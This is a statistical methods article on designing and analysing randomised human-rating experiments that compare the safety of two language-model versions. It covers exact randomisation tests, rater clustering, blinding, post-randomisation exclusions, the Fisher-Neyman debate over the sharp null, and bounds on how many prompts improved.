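Choosing whether to weight individuals or groups equally can reverse the conclusion. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Winning?*, constructed an example with three ordered outcomes and groups of between 20 and 1,000 people. Treatment helped people in the large groups and harmed those in the small ones. When every pair of people counted equally, the treated person did better 2.2 times as often as worse. When every pair of groups counted equally, the ratio was 0.88, which suggests harm. In a rating experiment, weighting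 ratings equally measures the effect across the ratings collected, while weighting raters equally measures the effect for the average rater. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to give every rater the same number of outputs.

The developer can also pair raters who were similarly strict on a set of practice outputs, and toss a coin within each pair. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (2022) describes the corresponding test, which leaves each pair as it is or swaps its two members, with equal probability. Pairing removes much of the variation between raters, but five pairs allow only 32 assignments. The smallest two-sided p-value is then 2/32, or 0.06, so ten raters are too few to pair for a two-sided test at 0.05. Twenty raters form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 assignments, and that is enough.

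### Both outputs side by side

In many evaluations, including the human comparison by Yuan and colleagues, both versions answer every prompt, and the same reviewer sees both answers in random order. The developer therefore assigns neither prompts nor raters to a version. Only the order of the answers is random, so the test can reshuffle only that order.

The sharp null for this design is that the label in each position would have been the same if the two outputs had swapped places. Suppose a rater sees the old version's refusal to discuss a neighbour's lock on the left and labels it "fully acceptable", and sees the new version's general remarks about locks on the right and labels them "borderline acceptable". Under the sharp null, the rater would have labelled the remarks "fully acceptable" on the left and the refusal "borderline acceptable" on the right. This is an odd hypothesis, because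 the rater would have to be labelling the positions without regard to the text.

The p-value is calculated the same way as with separate raters. If the new version receives the better label on eight of nine untied prompts, the one-sided p-value is 10/512. But rejecting the sharp null shows only that the labels did not depend on position alone, and few people would have believed that careful raters labelled by position alone. The sign test can also fail to reject this null when it is false for every prompt, as when the new version is clearly better on 50 prompts and clearly worse on another 50.

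Ham and colleagues' survey doesn't have this problem, because the computer drew the content of each profile at random, including the country of origin. It therefore makes sense to test the hypothesis that the country of origin made no difference to any choice. In a side-by-side safety comparison, the developer randomises only the layout. Separate raters are therefore better for testing the sharp null, although direct comparison may be better for other purposes, such as finding out which output people prefer.

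A developer can also use the random positions to test whether the order of presentation matters, as Ham and colleagues propose for their surveys. The null hypothesis is that each output would keep its label if it moved to the other side. The developer can hold the labels fixed to the outputs, reshuffle the positions, and count how often the output on the left has the better label. If the left output had received the better label on eight of nine untied prompts, the one-sided p-value would again be 0.02, but as evidence that raters favour the left.

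### What breaks the comparison

The most common mistake is probably to treat several ratings of the same output as independent. Suppose a developer randomly assigns four of eight prompts to the new version and the other four to the old one, and five raters label each output. Whichever version is used, all five raters call the output "fully acceptable" for four easy prompts and "clearly unsafe" for the other four. The new version gets at least three of the easy prompts in 17 of the 70 possible assignments. If it gets exactly three, it receives 15 of the 20 "fully acceptable" labels. Shuffling the 40 ratings separately then gives a one-sided p-value of 0.002, so the developer would falsely reject the sharp null in 24 per cent of experiments. Shuffling the eight prompts between versions gives the correct p-value, 17/70.

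The remedy is to combine each output's ratings before testing, for example by taking the median label or summing the midranks, and then to reshuffle whole outputs. Having more raters per output makes the combined rating more reliable but does not increase the number of units.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured the effect of a related mistake, treating ratings from the same annotator as independent. They simulated evaluations of automatic summaries with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. The systems were equally good on average, but individual annotators could prefer one of them. When the same three annotators rated everything, both the t-test and a shuffling test that ignored this dependence rejected the null hypothesis about 40 per cent of the time at a significance level of 0.05. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 3 percentage points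 above the intended 5 per cent.

These rejections are errors only if the claim is about annotators in general. If three annotators prefer one system, their labels depend on the system, and the sharp null is false for them. A randomisation test covers only the raters who took part, so a developer with three raters has little basis for saying what others would think. Steen and Markert recommend either averaging the ratings within separate blocks of annotators and documents, or fitting a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much annotators and documents vary. They also found that, for a fixed number of ratings, it was better to rate more summaries once than to rate the same ones repeatedly. Readers need to know who rated what to judge these choices, but only 26 of the 95 human evaluations in their survey described this in full.

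Raters who recognise the new version and believe it is safer may give its outputs better labels for that reason. The test can then correctly detect that the version affected the labels, while the developer wrongly attributes the change to safer content. Removing the models' names, as Yuan and colleagues did, is necessary but may not be enough. The older model refuses in one sentence, while the newer one adds guidance, so raters could learn to tell them apart after reading a few outputs.

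The developer can make the formatting uniform, avoid telling raters which behaviour the intervention is meant to produce, and give each rater few outputs. The developer can also ask raters at the end to guess which version wrote each output. Raters guessing at random would be right at least 60 times out of 100 only about 3 per cent of the time. A score that high is a reason to report the main result more cautiously, though it does not prove bias, because raters may have guessed that the safer output came from the newer version.

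Earlier outputs can also influence later labels, so changing the version on one prompt can change the label on another. The test remains valid for the broad hypothesis that no assignment of versions would have changed any label, but rejecting that hypothesis no longer shows that an output's own version affected its label. Having each rater label only one output would solve the problem but is expensive. A cheaper option is to keep sessions short and draw a separate random order for each rater, so that no single order affects everyone, though earlier outputs can still influence later labels.

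If a rater works through a whole batch from one version before switching to the other, the batch is the unit of randomisation. Liu and Zhong (2026) study such designs in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*. In their example, a ride-hailing company tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests but sets the fare separately for only 20 blocks of 1,000 requests, so there are only 20 independent assignments. Drivers' locations early in each block still reflect the previous fare, so the researchers might leave out the first 200 requests of each block. They have to fix that number in advance, and their test reassigns whole stretches of time that had the same fare throughout.

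A developer could similarly leave out the first few labels of each batch. Liu and Zhong also provide a test of whether the influence lasts longer than assumed. They test longer and longer periods and stop at the first one they cannot reject. That period is a lower bound, because a small experiment may fail to detect an influence that continues.

Leaving out labels by their position in a batch is harmless because the developer knows the positions before the draw, but dropping outputs because of what happened after the draw is not harmless. When Yuan and colleagues used automatic graders, they scored helpfulness only for outputs that the graders had found safe. This is a reasonable way to describe the safe outputs, but the two versions may then be compared on different prompts. Suppose the old version answers eight of ten prompts safely and in full, and the other two unsafely. The new version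 gives the same eight answers and safe but partial answers to the other two. Among safe outputs, the share that answers in full falls from 100 to 80 per cent, although the only change is that two unsafe answers became safe.

The same can happen if the developer discards blank outputs, refusals, or ratings from people who gave up. The developer can prevent this by keeping every unit in its assigned version and deciding beforehand what label a failed output receives. If raters can't label an output because the model crashed, the developer might run the test twice, first replacing every missing label with the best possible one, then with the worst.

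The developer can also spoil a sound experiment by choosing the statistic after seeing the results. In the Melbourne trial, the p-value fell from 0.083 to 0.004 when the statistic accounted for differences between wards. That adjustment was sensible, but only a researcher who had planned it could rely on the smaller p-value. The developer can avoid this problem by naming the statistic, or a combination of several, in advance. If it includes an adjustment estimated from the labels and the assignment, the developer has to re-estimate the adjustment after every reshuffle.

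### Current practice in comparing language models

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python tool that makes such tests easy to run from a table of scores for each test item and model. To compare two models that answered the same items, the tool flips the signs of the item differences and recalculates the mean, using every combination of signs for up to 12 items and random combinations for more. Because it works with numerical differences, a developer should not enter ordered labels as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Scoring the better output of each pair 1 and the other 0, or both 0 if they tie, turns the calculation into the sign test.

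The tool can also shuffle model names when two models answered different items, and correct for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine older language models on a test of general knowledge. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, including those that a reader of the ranking would ignore. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The analysis could not pair the answers to individual questions because they were not public. Pairing them might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

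Flipping each item separately is doubtful when many items are variations on the same problem. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks in which an AI agent has to turn application code into a running service. The tasks belong to 14 families, each with a shared structure, so when comparing two models, the researchers flipped their results for a whole family at a time. That gives 2^14, or 16,384, combinations of signs, few enough for a computer to list in full.

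Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75 per cent of the tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 53 per cent. Only 24 of the 16,384 combinations gave a gap at least that large in either direction, for a p-value of 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 73 per cent, and its gap from Gemini 3.6 Flash had a p-value of 0.59, so their order in the ranking means little. In a smaller comparison, an engineer working with Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23 of 25 tasks, and the model alone completed 18. Their results differed on seven tasks, and the engineer succeeded on six of them. The two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, so even this large difference could easily be due to chance.

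Automatic checks graded these tasks, but the same calculation works for human labels. The four designs above use random assignment, but here every model attempted every task, so nobody randomly assigned tasks to models. The flips therefore depend on the assumption that the two models' results within a family are interchangeable. A developer who wants the stronger guarantee has to randomise something about the rating, such as which rater reads which output.

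Ding and colleagues excluded a task only if a defect prevented a valid result for every model, and they did not allow anyone to rerun a model to get a better score. A safety evaluation needs the same rules, because a developer can easily find a reason to replace an embarrassing output.

### A protocol to fix before rating begins

1. Choose the prompts and any blocks, generate one output for each prompt and version that the design requires, and store the outputs. Do not replace any of them later.
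2. State what the experiment randomises and with what probabilities. Save the program that makes the draw, so that the test can use the same program to redraw the assignments.
3. Set the number of raters and the number of outputs for each. Check that the design has enough possible assignments for the p-value to fall below the limit.
4. Remove the versions' names and make the formatting uniform. Draw a random order for each rater, and decide how to check whether raters recognise the versions.
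5. Say how to combine several ratings of the same output, and whether each rating or each rater has equal weight.
6. Name the main statistic, the limit for rejection, and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. If there are several statistics or groups of prompts, say how the test will allow for that.
7. Decide what to do about failed outputs, missing labels and raters who withdraw. No rule for leaving anything out should depend on the version or the label.
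8. Publish the number of raters and who rated what, along with the labels for every assigned unit and the results of all the planned tests.

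## Whether "no label would have changed" is a sensible hypothesis

The sharp null makes the exact test possible, but many statisticians think nobody should want to test it. Applied to two versions of a model, their argument has four steps:

1. The two versions write different texts.
2. Given enough prompts, different texts will get different labels somewhere.
3. The sharp null is therefore false, and the developer knows this before collecting any ratings.
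4. Rejecting a hypothesis that everyone already knows to be false teaches nothing.

The first three steps hold for many interventions, but not all. The fourth is wrong because the same p-value also tests a hypothesis that can be true.

### Neyman's and Gelman's objections

Jerzy Neyman objected to Fisher's sharp null hypothesis in 1935, in a paper on field trials that he read to the Royal Statistical Society. He wanted to know which crop variety would yield more over a large field. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* quotes him as saying it was "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to the local soil. Caughey and colleagues trace the description of the sharp null as "uninteresting and academic" to the same occasion. Similarly, for a developer who has to release one version to everybody, the number of unsafe outputs across all users matters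 more than whether a particular prompt about fireworks gets a different label.

Fisher replied furiously that Neyman had misunderstood what the test was for, but he allowed that Neyman's question might be the more important one. In a 1952 textbook on experimental design, Oscar Kempthorne found a use for both hypotheses. He thought Fisher's suited fundamental research, which aims to discover that treatments act differently on different plots and to explain why, and Neyman's suited experiments on a particular batch of material that would later go into production. By that division, Neyman's hypothesis suits a decision about which version to release, and Fisher's suits research into how a training method works.

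Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, argues that Fisher usually assumed that each treatment adds the same amount to every unit, rather than assuming the sharp null. Under that assumption, the dispute between the two nulls disappears, because an effect that averages zero must be zero for every unit. This doesn't work for ordered labels, because adding the same amount to every label requires distances between them.

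The statistician Andrew Gelman put it more bluntly in a 2011 blog post, *Why it doesn’t make sense in general to form confidence intervals*, where he wrote that Fisher's exact test "almost never makes sense" because it tests "an uninteresting hypothesis of exactly zero effects". In a later post, *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher* (2013), he added that null hypotheses in nontrivial problems "can never be true anyway", and that he would rather estimate an average effect. But he also wrote that he would go with Fisher for a pure null hypothesis. He could imagine a zero effect, but he could not believe in a treatment that adds exactly five points to every unit, the kind of constant effect researchers often assume when they use Fisher's test to estimate the size of an effect.

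Gelman also objected that the test treats group sizes and outcome totals as fixed across repetitions of the study, when real studies seldom fix both. This objection has little force in a randomised rating experiment, because the developer fixes the number of prompts for each version and, if the sharp null is true, the label totals are the same under every assignment.

### How many labels an intervention changes

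Step 1 is true of almost any retrained model, because retraining shifts the probabilities of words everywhere. But some interventions operate only in certain conversations. OpenAI made both kinds of change to ChatGPT in 2025. It updated the default model, and it began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Under a rule like this, a user who asks for a cake recipe gets the same model as before.

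Such a rule can leave nearly every output unchanged. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03 per cent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05 per cent show signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain on average one that shows signs of suicidal thinking, and 37 per cent of such samples would contain none. If re-routing those messages were the developer's only change, the sharp null could easily be true of the whole sample.

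Step 2 doesn't account for how different two answers can be and still get the same label. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two answers about treatment, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Both make the same recommendation, so a careful rater would give them the same label. With only four labels, even answers that differ in substance can both be "fully acceptable".

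Whether some label changes then depends on the number of prompts. If each prompt independently has a chance q of getting a different label from the other version, the chance of at least one change among n prompts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one label would change is 18 per cent for 200 prompts and 86 per cent for 2,000. A developer who retrains a model usually hopes for a much larger q, so the critics are almost certainly right that a broad intervention would change some label among a few hundred prompts.

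It is hard to tell from published totals how many labels changed, because gains and losses cancel out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of outputs that automatic graders accepted before and after the October update. It rose from 78.0 to 79.1 per cent for threatening hate and from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent for mental health. If both versions answered the same prompts, the verdict could have changed for anywhere from 1.1 to 42.9 per cent of them on threatening hate, and for 65 to 80 per cent on mental health.

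### The same version in both arms

The sharp null can be false even when the developer changes nothing, as in an A/A comparison, where both arms of the experiment use the old version. Many models word their answers differently each time, so two outputs can differ by chance alone, as Rauba and colleagues warn. Raters also vary, since a person who hesitates between two labels may choose a different one on another day.

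Suppose that in either arm, every prompt has an 80 per cent chance of a D ("fully acceptable"), 10 per cent of a C, 6 per cent of a B and 4 per cent of an A ("clearly unsafe"). Two independent labels for the same prompt match with probability

0.80² + 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.655.

Among 200 prompts, about 69 would therefore have two different potential labels. The chance that all 200 pairs match is about 1 in 10^37, so the sharp null is practically certain to be false, even though nobody would say that the choice of arm affected the ratings.

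The equal-distribution null, under which each unit has the same probability of each label in both versions, better expresses the idea that "the intervention did nothing". It is true in every A/A comparison, however many individual labels differ. Zhong (2025), in *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments*, makes the same distinction for outcomes on a continuous scale. If a unit's two potential outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, they will practically never be equal, so the sharp null is false even though the treatment doesn't change the distribution.

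### Why the test still controls false rejections

The earlier proof that false rejections stay within the limit assumed that every unit's label was fixed. Changing the order of events shows why the limit also holds in an A/A comparison. In an imaginary experiment, the model writes one output for each of eight prompts, and a rater labels each output. A random draw then assigns four of the outputs to the "new" arm. Because the labels exist before the draw, the sharp null is true, and the developer rejects it at most 5 per cent of the time. The model and the raters behave the same way in both arms, so the data have the same probabilities in the real experiment as in the imaginary one. The rate of false rejections is therefore also the same.

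The argument also covers two different versions that satisfy the equal-distribution null. Let W be the random assignment and Y the list of observed labels, and let p_i(y) be the probability that unit i gets label y, which is the same under both versions. If the labels of different units are independent of one another, then for any possible assignment w,

P(Y = y given W = w) = p_1(y_1) × p_2(y_2) × … × p_n(y_n).

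The assignment w does not appear on the right-hand side. The labels are therefore independent of the assignment, and seeing all of them reveals nothing about which prompts went to which version:

P(W = w given Y = y) = P(W = w).

Given any set of eight labels, all 70 assignments are still equally likely, and by the earlier proof at most 5 per cent of them lead to a rejection. Because this is true of every set, the overall rejection rate is also at most 5 per cent.

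Zhong proves a more general result that covers any kind of treatment and allows the random assignment to depend on known features of the units. His hypothesis is that the whole list of observed outcomes is independent of the assignment. This is stronger than assuming equal probabilities for each unit separately, and the difference matters when labels rise and fall together.

Suppose the new version picks one of two sets of standing instructions at random when the experiment begins and keeps it throughout. One set makes all ten of its outputs fully acceptable, and the other makes all ten clearly unsafe. The old version also answers ten prompts, and each of its outputs has an independent 50 per cent chance of being fully acceptable and is otherwise clearly unsafe. Every prompt then has a 50 per cent chance of either label under both versions, but a one-sided rank sum test at the 0.05 level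 will give a significant result in favour of the new version in 41 per cent of experiments. To avoid this, the developer can make the new version pick its instructions afresh for every prompt.

The 5 per cent is an average over all the outputs the model might have written. If the developer stores one output per prompt for each arm before the draw, an unlucky batch can push the rejection rate well above 5 per cent. Suppose, in an A/A comparison with eight prompts, that A and D are the only labels and are equally likely. One batch in 65,536 will have a D for every output in the "new" arm and an A for every output in the "old" one, and all 70 assignments will then lead to a rejection. Most batches are far more balanced, but a developer who wants to check the 5 per cent rate has to generate new outputs for each draw instead of reusing the stored ones.

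Step 4 of the critics' argument fails because a small p-value is evidence against both the sharp null and the equal-distribution null. It therefore indicates more than the variation a model shows when compared with itself.

The equal-distribution null is probably false too for any broad intervention, as a critic could point out, because retraining shifts the probability of each label at least slightly. But an experiment may not be able to detect so small a difference. Suppose the new version raises the share of D from 90.0 to 90.1 per cent. The developer would need about 1.4 million outputs from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With 500 outputs from each, the test would reject about as rarely as in an A/A comparison. A rejection in an experiment of that size is therefore evidence of a larger change than the slight one expected from any retraining.

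A/A comparisons are also a good way to check an experiment for faults. If the assignment program doesn't match the test, or the formatting gives away which arm an output belongs to, the p-values may be too small too often. If the experiment has no such faults, 20 independent A/A comparisons should produce about one rejection at 0.05, and will produce four or more less than 2 per cent of the time. The comparisons have to use real raters, because splitting old ratings at random on a computer only checks the software.

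### Shuffling labels that nobody randomised

The proof depends entirely on the random draw. Suppose a developer instead has 500 ratings of the old version from August and 500 of the new version from October, and shuffles the 1,000 labels between the two months. This is a permutation test in Hemerik and Goeman's sense. It is valid only if the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reordering is as probable as the order that occurred.

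A randomised experiment doesn't need to assume that the labels are exchangeable. The labels of a dangerous prompt and a harmless one are not, but each prompt had the same chance of being assigned to the new version.

Zhang and Zhao propose the name "quasi-randomisation test" for any test that does not rest on physical randomisation. If a researcher pairs similar-looking units that have already had different treatments, someone may later discover an overlooked difference between them.

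For ratings, the most likely such difference is in the raters. Suppose the developer never changed the model, but the raters became stricter between August and October, so that the share of outputs they called fully acceptable fell from 90 to 80 per cent. With 500 ratings from each month, a two-sided permutation test on that share would correctly reject the hypothesis in about 99 of 100 such comparisons, but the raters would have caused the change, not the model. OpenAI gives a related warning that its tools for measuring sensitive conversations change over time, so later results may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

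*Randomization Inference* (2024) gives a general condition under which reshuffling exactly controls false rejections with any statistic, and notes that such tests are often approximately valid in large samples even when the condition fails. More data can therefore make a test approximately valid when its shuffles only roughly match the null hypothesis, but it can't separate a change in the model from a change in the raters that happened at the same time.

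Shuffling the wrong thing can also distort an estimate of an effect's size, as happened in Zhang and Zhao's reanalysis of the Melbourne hospital trial. They calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals, which contain the effect sizes that the test does not reject, for the logarithm of patients' length of stay. When they reshuffled the patients' wards, the interval was 0.30 to 0.42 using a simple difference in means and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for wards, so the two did not overlap. When they reshuffled the order in which wards stopped their weekend services, which the trial had randomised, the intervals were −0.09 to 0.72 and 0.06 to 0.30. These two are compatible, although the first is very wide.

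Exchangeability is sometimes easy to defend. Rauba and colleagues test whether changing the prompt or the model alters the meaning of the answers. They draw many outputs before the change and the same number after it, and use software to score how similar each pair is in meaning. The statistic compares the similarities among the original outputs with those between original and later outputs. To get a p-value, they reshuffle the outputs between "before" and "after" and recalculate the statistic. Because the computer draws every output independently, the outputs are exchangeable if the change had no effect. Human labels don't have this guarantee unless the developer randomises which outputs the raters see and when.

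### How often raters disagree

Experts can label the same response differently, even in their own field and with only two options. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a response was desirable or undesirable, two clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so they disagreed on about one response in four. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, which seems a reasonable description for hard cases of psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance.

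By the proof above, disagreement of this kind doesn't produce false rejections in a randomised experiment. It does hide real effects. As a rough model, suppose each response has a correct verdict and each clinician misses it with probability e, independently and equally often in both directions. Two clinicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 74 per cent implies that e is about 0.15. If the true share of undesirable responses falls by d, the share that clinicians report falls by only

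(1 − 2e) × d,

so a fall of 10 percentage points would look like a fall of about 7. The developer would need more than twice as many ratings to detect it as with perfect raters.

Experts also disagree because they have different standards, as the psychiatrists did in the study by Jafari and colleagues. One of them gave the same score to 332 of 360 responses. Such a rater would repeat their own earlier score at least 85 per cent of the time even if they scored at random in those proportions. Raters can therefore be consistent with their own earlier scores and still agree very little with one another.

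Disagreement between raters and inconsistency within one rater affect the sharp null differently. If different people would label a prompt's outputs from the old and new versions, their different standards can make the two potential labels differ. If the same person would label either output, the labels can differ only because of that person's inconsistency or a difference in the text. OpenAI's figures cover disagreement between clinicians, which is easier to measure. To measure a rater's inconsistency, a developer can mix outputs the rater has already labelled into a later session, after enough time for the rater to have forgotten them. If 12 of 100 repeated outputs get a different label, the developer can expect rereading the same text to change roughly 12% of labels.

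### The case for testing it anyway

A developer can test the sharp null without first deciding how far apart the labels are, and the test is exact even with eight prompts. Other hypotheses require more decisions or more data. Ding finds that Fisher's test is often less powerful than Neyman's for detecting an average effect, but still considers it useful for small samples and exact inference. He also notes that earlier statisticians called both Fisher's and Neyman's hypotheses artificial, because each requires some quantity to be exactly zero.

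Caughey and colleagues attribute another defence to the economist Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin, who recommend the test as a first check on whether the treatment had any effect. In a comment on Gelman's 2011 post, Imbens wrote that if a randomisation test based on ranks found little evidence of an effect, he would be unlikely to believe a precise effect estimated by a more elaborate model. He uses the test to find out whether the data are rich enough to support precise conclusions, not because he thinks the interesting question is whether every effect in the population is zero.

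Imbens was thinking partly of experiments that randomise whole communities of very different sizes. In these experiments, the average effect per person may be impossible to estimate well because a few large communities dominate it, but a test can still show that the treatment had some effect. An experiment that assigns versions to raters can have the same problem if two or three people do most of the rating.

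He also conceded to the critics that a policy maker learns little of use from hearing that a programme certainly has some effect, but not whether the effect is usually good or bad. Gelman replied that it can be helpful to know that a pattern could easily have arisen by chance. The two men disagree less about the test than about how prominent it should be in an analysis.

Using the test to screen safety interventions requires more caution than Imbens suggests. He would usually stop if a rank test finds no evidence of an effect, though he allows that a treatment might change the spread of the outcomes without changing their general level. This exception is important for safety ratings because the rank sum test can miss the disappearance of every clearly unsafe output, as it did in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs. The screen should therefore include a statistic for the lowest cut, and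 if the experiment was small, a large p-value should be treated as a reason to collect more ratings.

### Changes that leave the label shares alone

Some changes are invisible to any test that compares the two versions' label shares. Suppose 300 prompts have these potential labels:

| Number of prompts | Label under the old version | Label under the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | B, borderline unsafe | C, borderline acceptable |
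| 100 | C, borderline acceptable | D, fully acceptable |
| 100 | D, fully acceptable | B, borderline unsafe |

The new version changes every prompt's label, raising two thirds of them by one label and lowering the rest by two. But each version would produce 100 Bs, 100 Cs and 100 Ds, so the two versions have the same mean score, whatever number each label stands for.

If the developer draws prompts at random from a large pool with this pattern and sends each to one version, each observed label is equally likely to be B, C or D in both arms. An A/A comparison in which each prompt has an equal chance of the three labels would produce data with the same probabilities, so no test can tell the two situations apart, however many prompts it uses.

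If the experiment consists of exactly these 300 prompts, with 150 for each version, a two-sided rank sum test is even less likely to reject, doing so about once in 10,000 experiments rather than 5 times in 100. If the random assignment gives the new version too many prompts of one kind, both versions' labels rise together, so the gap between them hardly changes. Ding points out that this relationship between a unit's two potential outcomes is central to the theory of randomisation tests but plays no part in the theory of permutation tests, which treats the units as a sample from an infinite population.

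Lu and colleagues give another pattern in which three labels are again equally common, but a unit's two potential labels are independent. A third of the units therefore keep their label, a third improve and a third get worse. An A/A comparison would typically produce this pattern if the labels came entirely from chance.

The developer can find the first table by having both versions answer every prompt and using separate raters for each version. If the raters use the labels consistently, the new version gets the better label on 200 prompts and the worse one on 100, and the sign test gives a p-value far below one in a million. This result needs careful wording, because a user who sends one of the 300 prompts at random is exactly as likely as before to get a borderline unsafe answer.

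Labels can also stay the same while safety changes. Suppose each rater sees ten outputs from only one version and gets used to what that version writes. The rater calls the worst of the ten clearly unsafe, the next two borderline unsafe, and the best three fully acceptable. If the new version's outputs are all less harmful but raters still assign labels by rank in this way, both versions will have identical label shares. The sharp null may then be true of the labels, and it would be correct not to reject it, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the intervention had failed.

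Mixing outputs from both versions in each rater's session makes this much less likely, because each rater then applies the same standard to both. If raters must see only one version, the developer can add the same few stored outputs, unmarked, to every session. If the group rating the new version labels these shared outputs more harshly than chance would explain, its standards have shifted.

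## Weaker hypotheses that the same test can address

A developer who rejects the sharp null has evidence that the version changed at least one label, but the change could have been for the worse. The same shuffling calculation can support more useful claims if the developer chooses a statistic that suits the claim.

### The no-improvement null

The no-improvement null allows labels to get worse but not better:

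Y_i(new) ≤ Y_i(old) for every unit i,

where ≤ means "no better than". Unlike the sharp null, it doesn't determine the missing labels. If the new version's answer about the neighbour's lock received "borderline acceptable", the old version's answer could have received that label or "fully acceptable". Caughey and colleagues proved that the p-value for the sharp null is nevertheless valid for this broader hypothesis. The test has to be one-sided, and its statistic must never fall when a new-version label rises or an old-version label falls. The rank sum qualifies because raising a new-version label can turn losses into ties or wins, but never the reverse.

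The theorem holds because, when the null is true, any errors in the shuffled ratings favour the new version. Suppose the old version's answer to a prompt would be rated D ("fully acceptable") and the new version's would be rated C ("borderline acceptable"). If the old version answered, the developer saw a D, and a shuffle that moves the prompt to the new version keeps that D instead of the C the new version would have earned. If the new version answered, the developer saw a C, and a shuffle that moves the prompt to the old version keeps that C instead of the D the old version would have earned. Every shuffled statistic is therefore at least as high as the one the same assignment would really have produced, so the p-value can be too large but not too small, and the false-rejection rate stays within the limit.

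In the eight-output example, the one-sided p-value of 3/70 is therefore also evidence against the no-improvement null. The theorem covers the count of new-version outputs at or above a cut, and it covers Stephenson ranks as long as tied outputs share the average of their scores. It doesn't cover the two-sided test or total variation, because both also respond when the new version's labels get worse. The theorem also applies to blocked experiments, and the one-sided sign test meets its condition when separate raters label the two versions.

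Caughey and colleagues state the theorem for numerical outcomes and for any upper bound on the effects, such as "no unit gains more than five points". A bound of five points requires a scale, but a bound of zero only requires knowing which of two labels is better, so its result is the same under every order-preserving recoding.

The labels can also vary by chance, as in an A/A comparison. Suppose that, for every prompt, the new version is no more likely than the old one to reach any cut, and that labels of different prompts are independent. We can then model both potential labels for a prompt as determined by one random number, with higher numbers never giving worse labels. Each label keeps its correct probabilities, and the new one is never better than the old one, so the theorem applies. A rejection is therefore evidence that the new version is more likely to reach some cut on at least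 one prompt.

The conclusion that at least one unit improved is weak and doesn't rule out harm to other units. Suppose the old version is clearly unsafe on 40 of 1,000 prompts and the new version on none, but the new version also lowers the rating on 300 other prompts from "fully acceptable" to "borderline acceptable". If each version answers 500 prompts, about 20 clearly unsafe outputs will appear, all from the old version. The one-sided test at the lowest cut will give a p-value of about one in a million, although more than seven times as many prompts got worse as improved.

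### The mirror test for harm

To look for harm, the developer swaps the roles of the two versions. The null hypothesis is now that no unit's label is worse under the new version, and the p-value is the share of assignments that give the new version a rank sum no higher than the real one. Rejecting this null shows that at least one label got worse, so the intervention is not a Pareto improvement, a change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

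A single rank sum can't be both unusually high and unusually low, but tests at different cuts can find improvement and harm in the same experiment. In the earlier example with 100 outputs from each version, the new version had fewer clearly unsafe outputs but also fewer that were at least borderline acceptable. Suppose a randomised experiment with 200 outputs from each version gave the same proportions:

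| Cut | Old version | New version | Null hypothesis | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| borderline unsafe or better | 180 | 196 | no prompt rises past this cut | 0.0006 |
| borderline acceptable or better | 160 | 140 | no prompt falls below this cut | 0.014 |

If the developer planned both tests and ran each at a significance level of 0.025, the chance of any false rejection is at most 0.05. Both tests reject, so some prompts moved out of "clearly unsafe" and others fell from the acceptable half of the scale to the unsafe half. A safety team could use that result to decide which prompts to examine next.

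### How many units improved

The developer can also use the method of Caughey and colleagues to test the hypothesis that at most j units improved. The developer assumes the worst case, in which the j best-rated new-version outputs are the ones that improved and the old version would have done as badly as possible on those units. The developer then moves these outputs to the bottom of the ranking and recalculates the rank sum. If the result is still significant, the developer can conclude that more than j units improved. The smallest j that the test doesn't reject is a lower bound on the number improved.

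The bound can be surprisingly low. Suppose all ten new-version outputs are fully acceptable and all ten old-version outputs are borderline unsafe. The new version wins all 100 pairwise comparisons, and only one of the 184,756 possible assignments would do as well. Each output that moves to the bottom loses its ten wins:

| Outputs moved to the bottom | Wins left out of 100 | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
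| 0 | 100 | 0.000005 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.07 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the developer can claim only that at least three of the 20 prompts improved.

The developer must break ties at random here instead of using midranks. Every possible set of missing labels then has ranks from 1 to 20, so one list of rank sums works for all of them. With midranks, each set would need its own list. However, two random orders can give different bounds, especially when most outputs share the top label. To avoid choosing the order that gives the better bound, the developer can save the random order before rating begins.

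The bound also depends on the rank scores. Moving outputs to the bottom lowers the rank sum sharply, which is why Caughey and colleagues prefer Stephenson ranks for this purpose. A more extreme option doubles the score with every rank, so that the total depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked outputs. With six outputs moved to the bottom, the new version still has the top four ranks. This happens in 8,008 of the 184,756 assignments, for a p-value of 0.043, so the bound rises from three to seven. But if a single old-version output had ranked first, the p-value would have been at least one half even with no outputs moved. Combining several rank statistics protects against choosing scores that happen to suit the data poorly.

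Kim and colleagues describe a tighter method by Chen and Li (2026). The worst case above places all the improved units among the prompts that the new version answered, so the bound covers only those ten prompts. Chen and Li calculate a separate bound for each arm, swapping the versions' roles for the second arm, and add the two. Each bound must hold with 97.5 per cent confidence for the total to hold with 95 per cent confidence. In the example, the p-value of 0.012 for two moved outputs is still below 0.025, so each arm has at least three improved prompts and the total is at least six. With the doubling scores, the total is at least 12.

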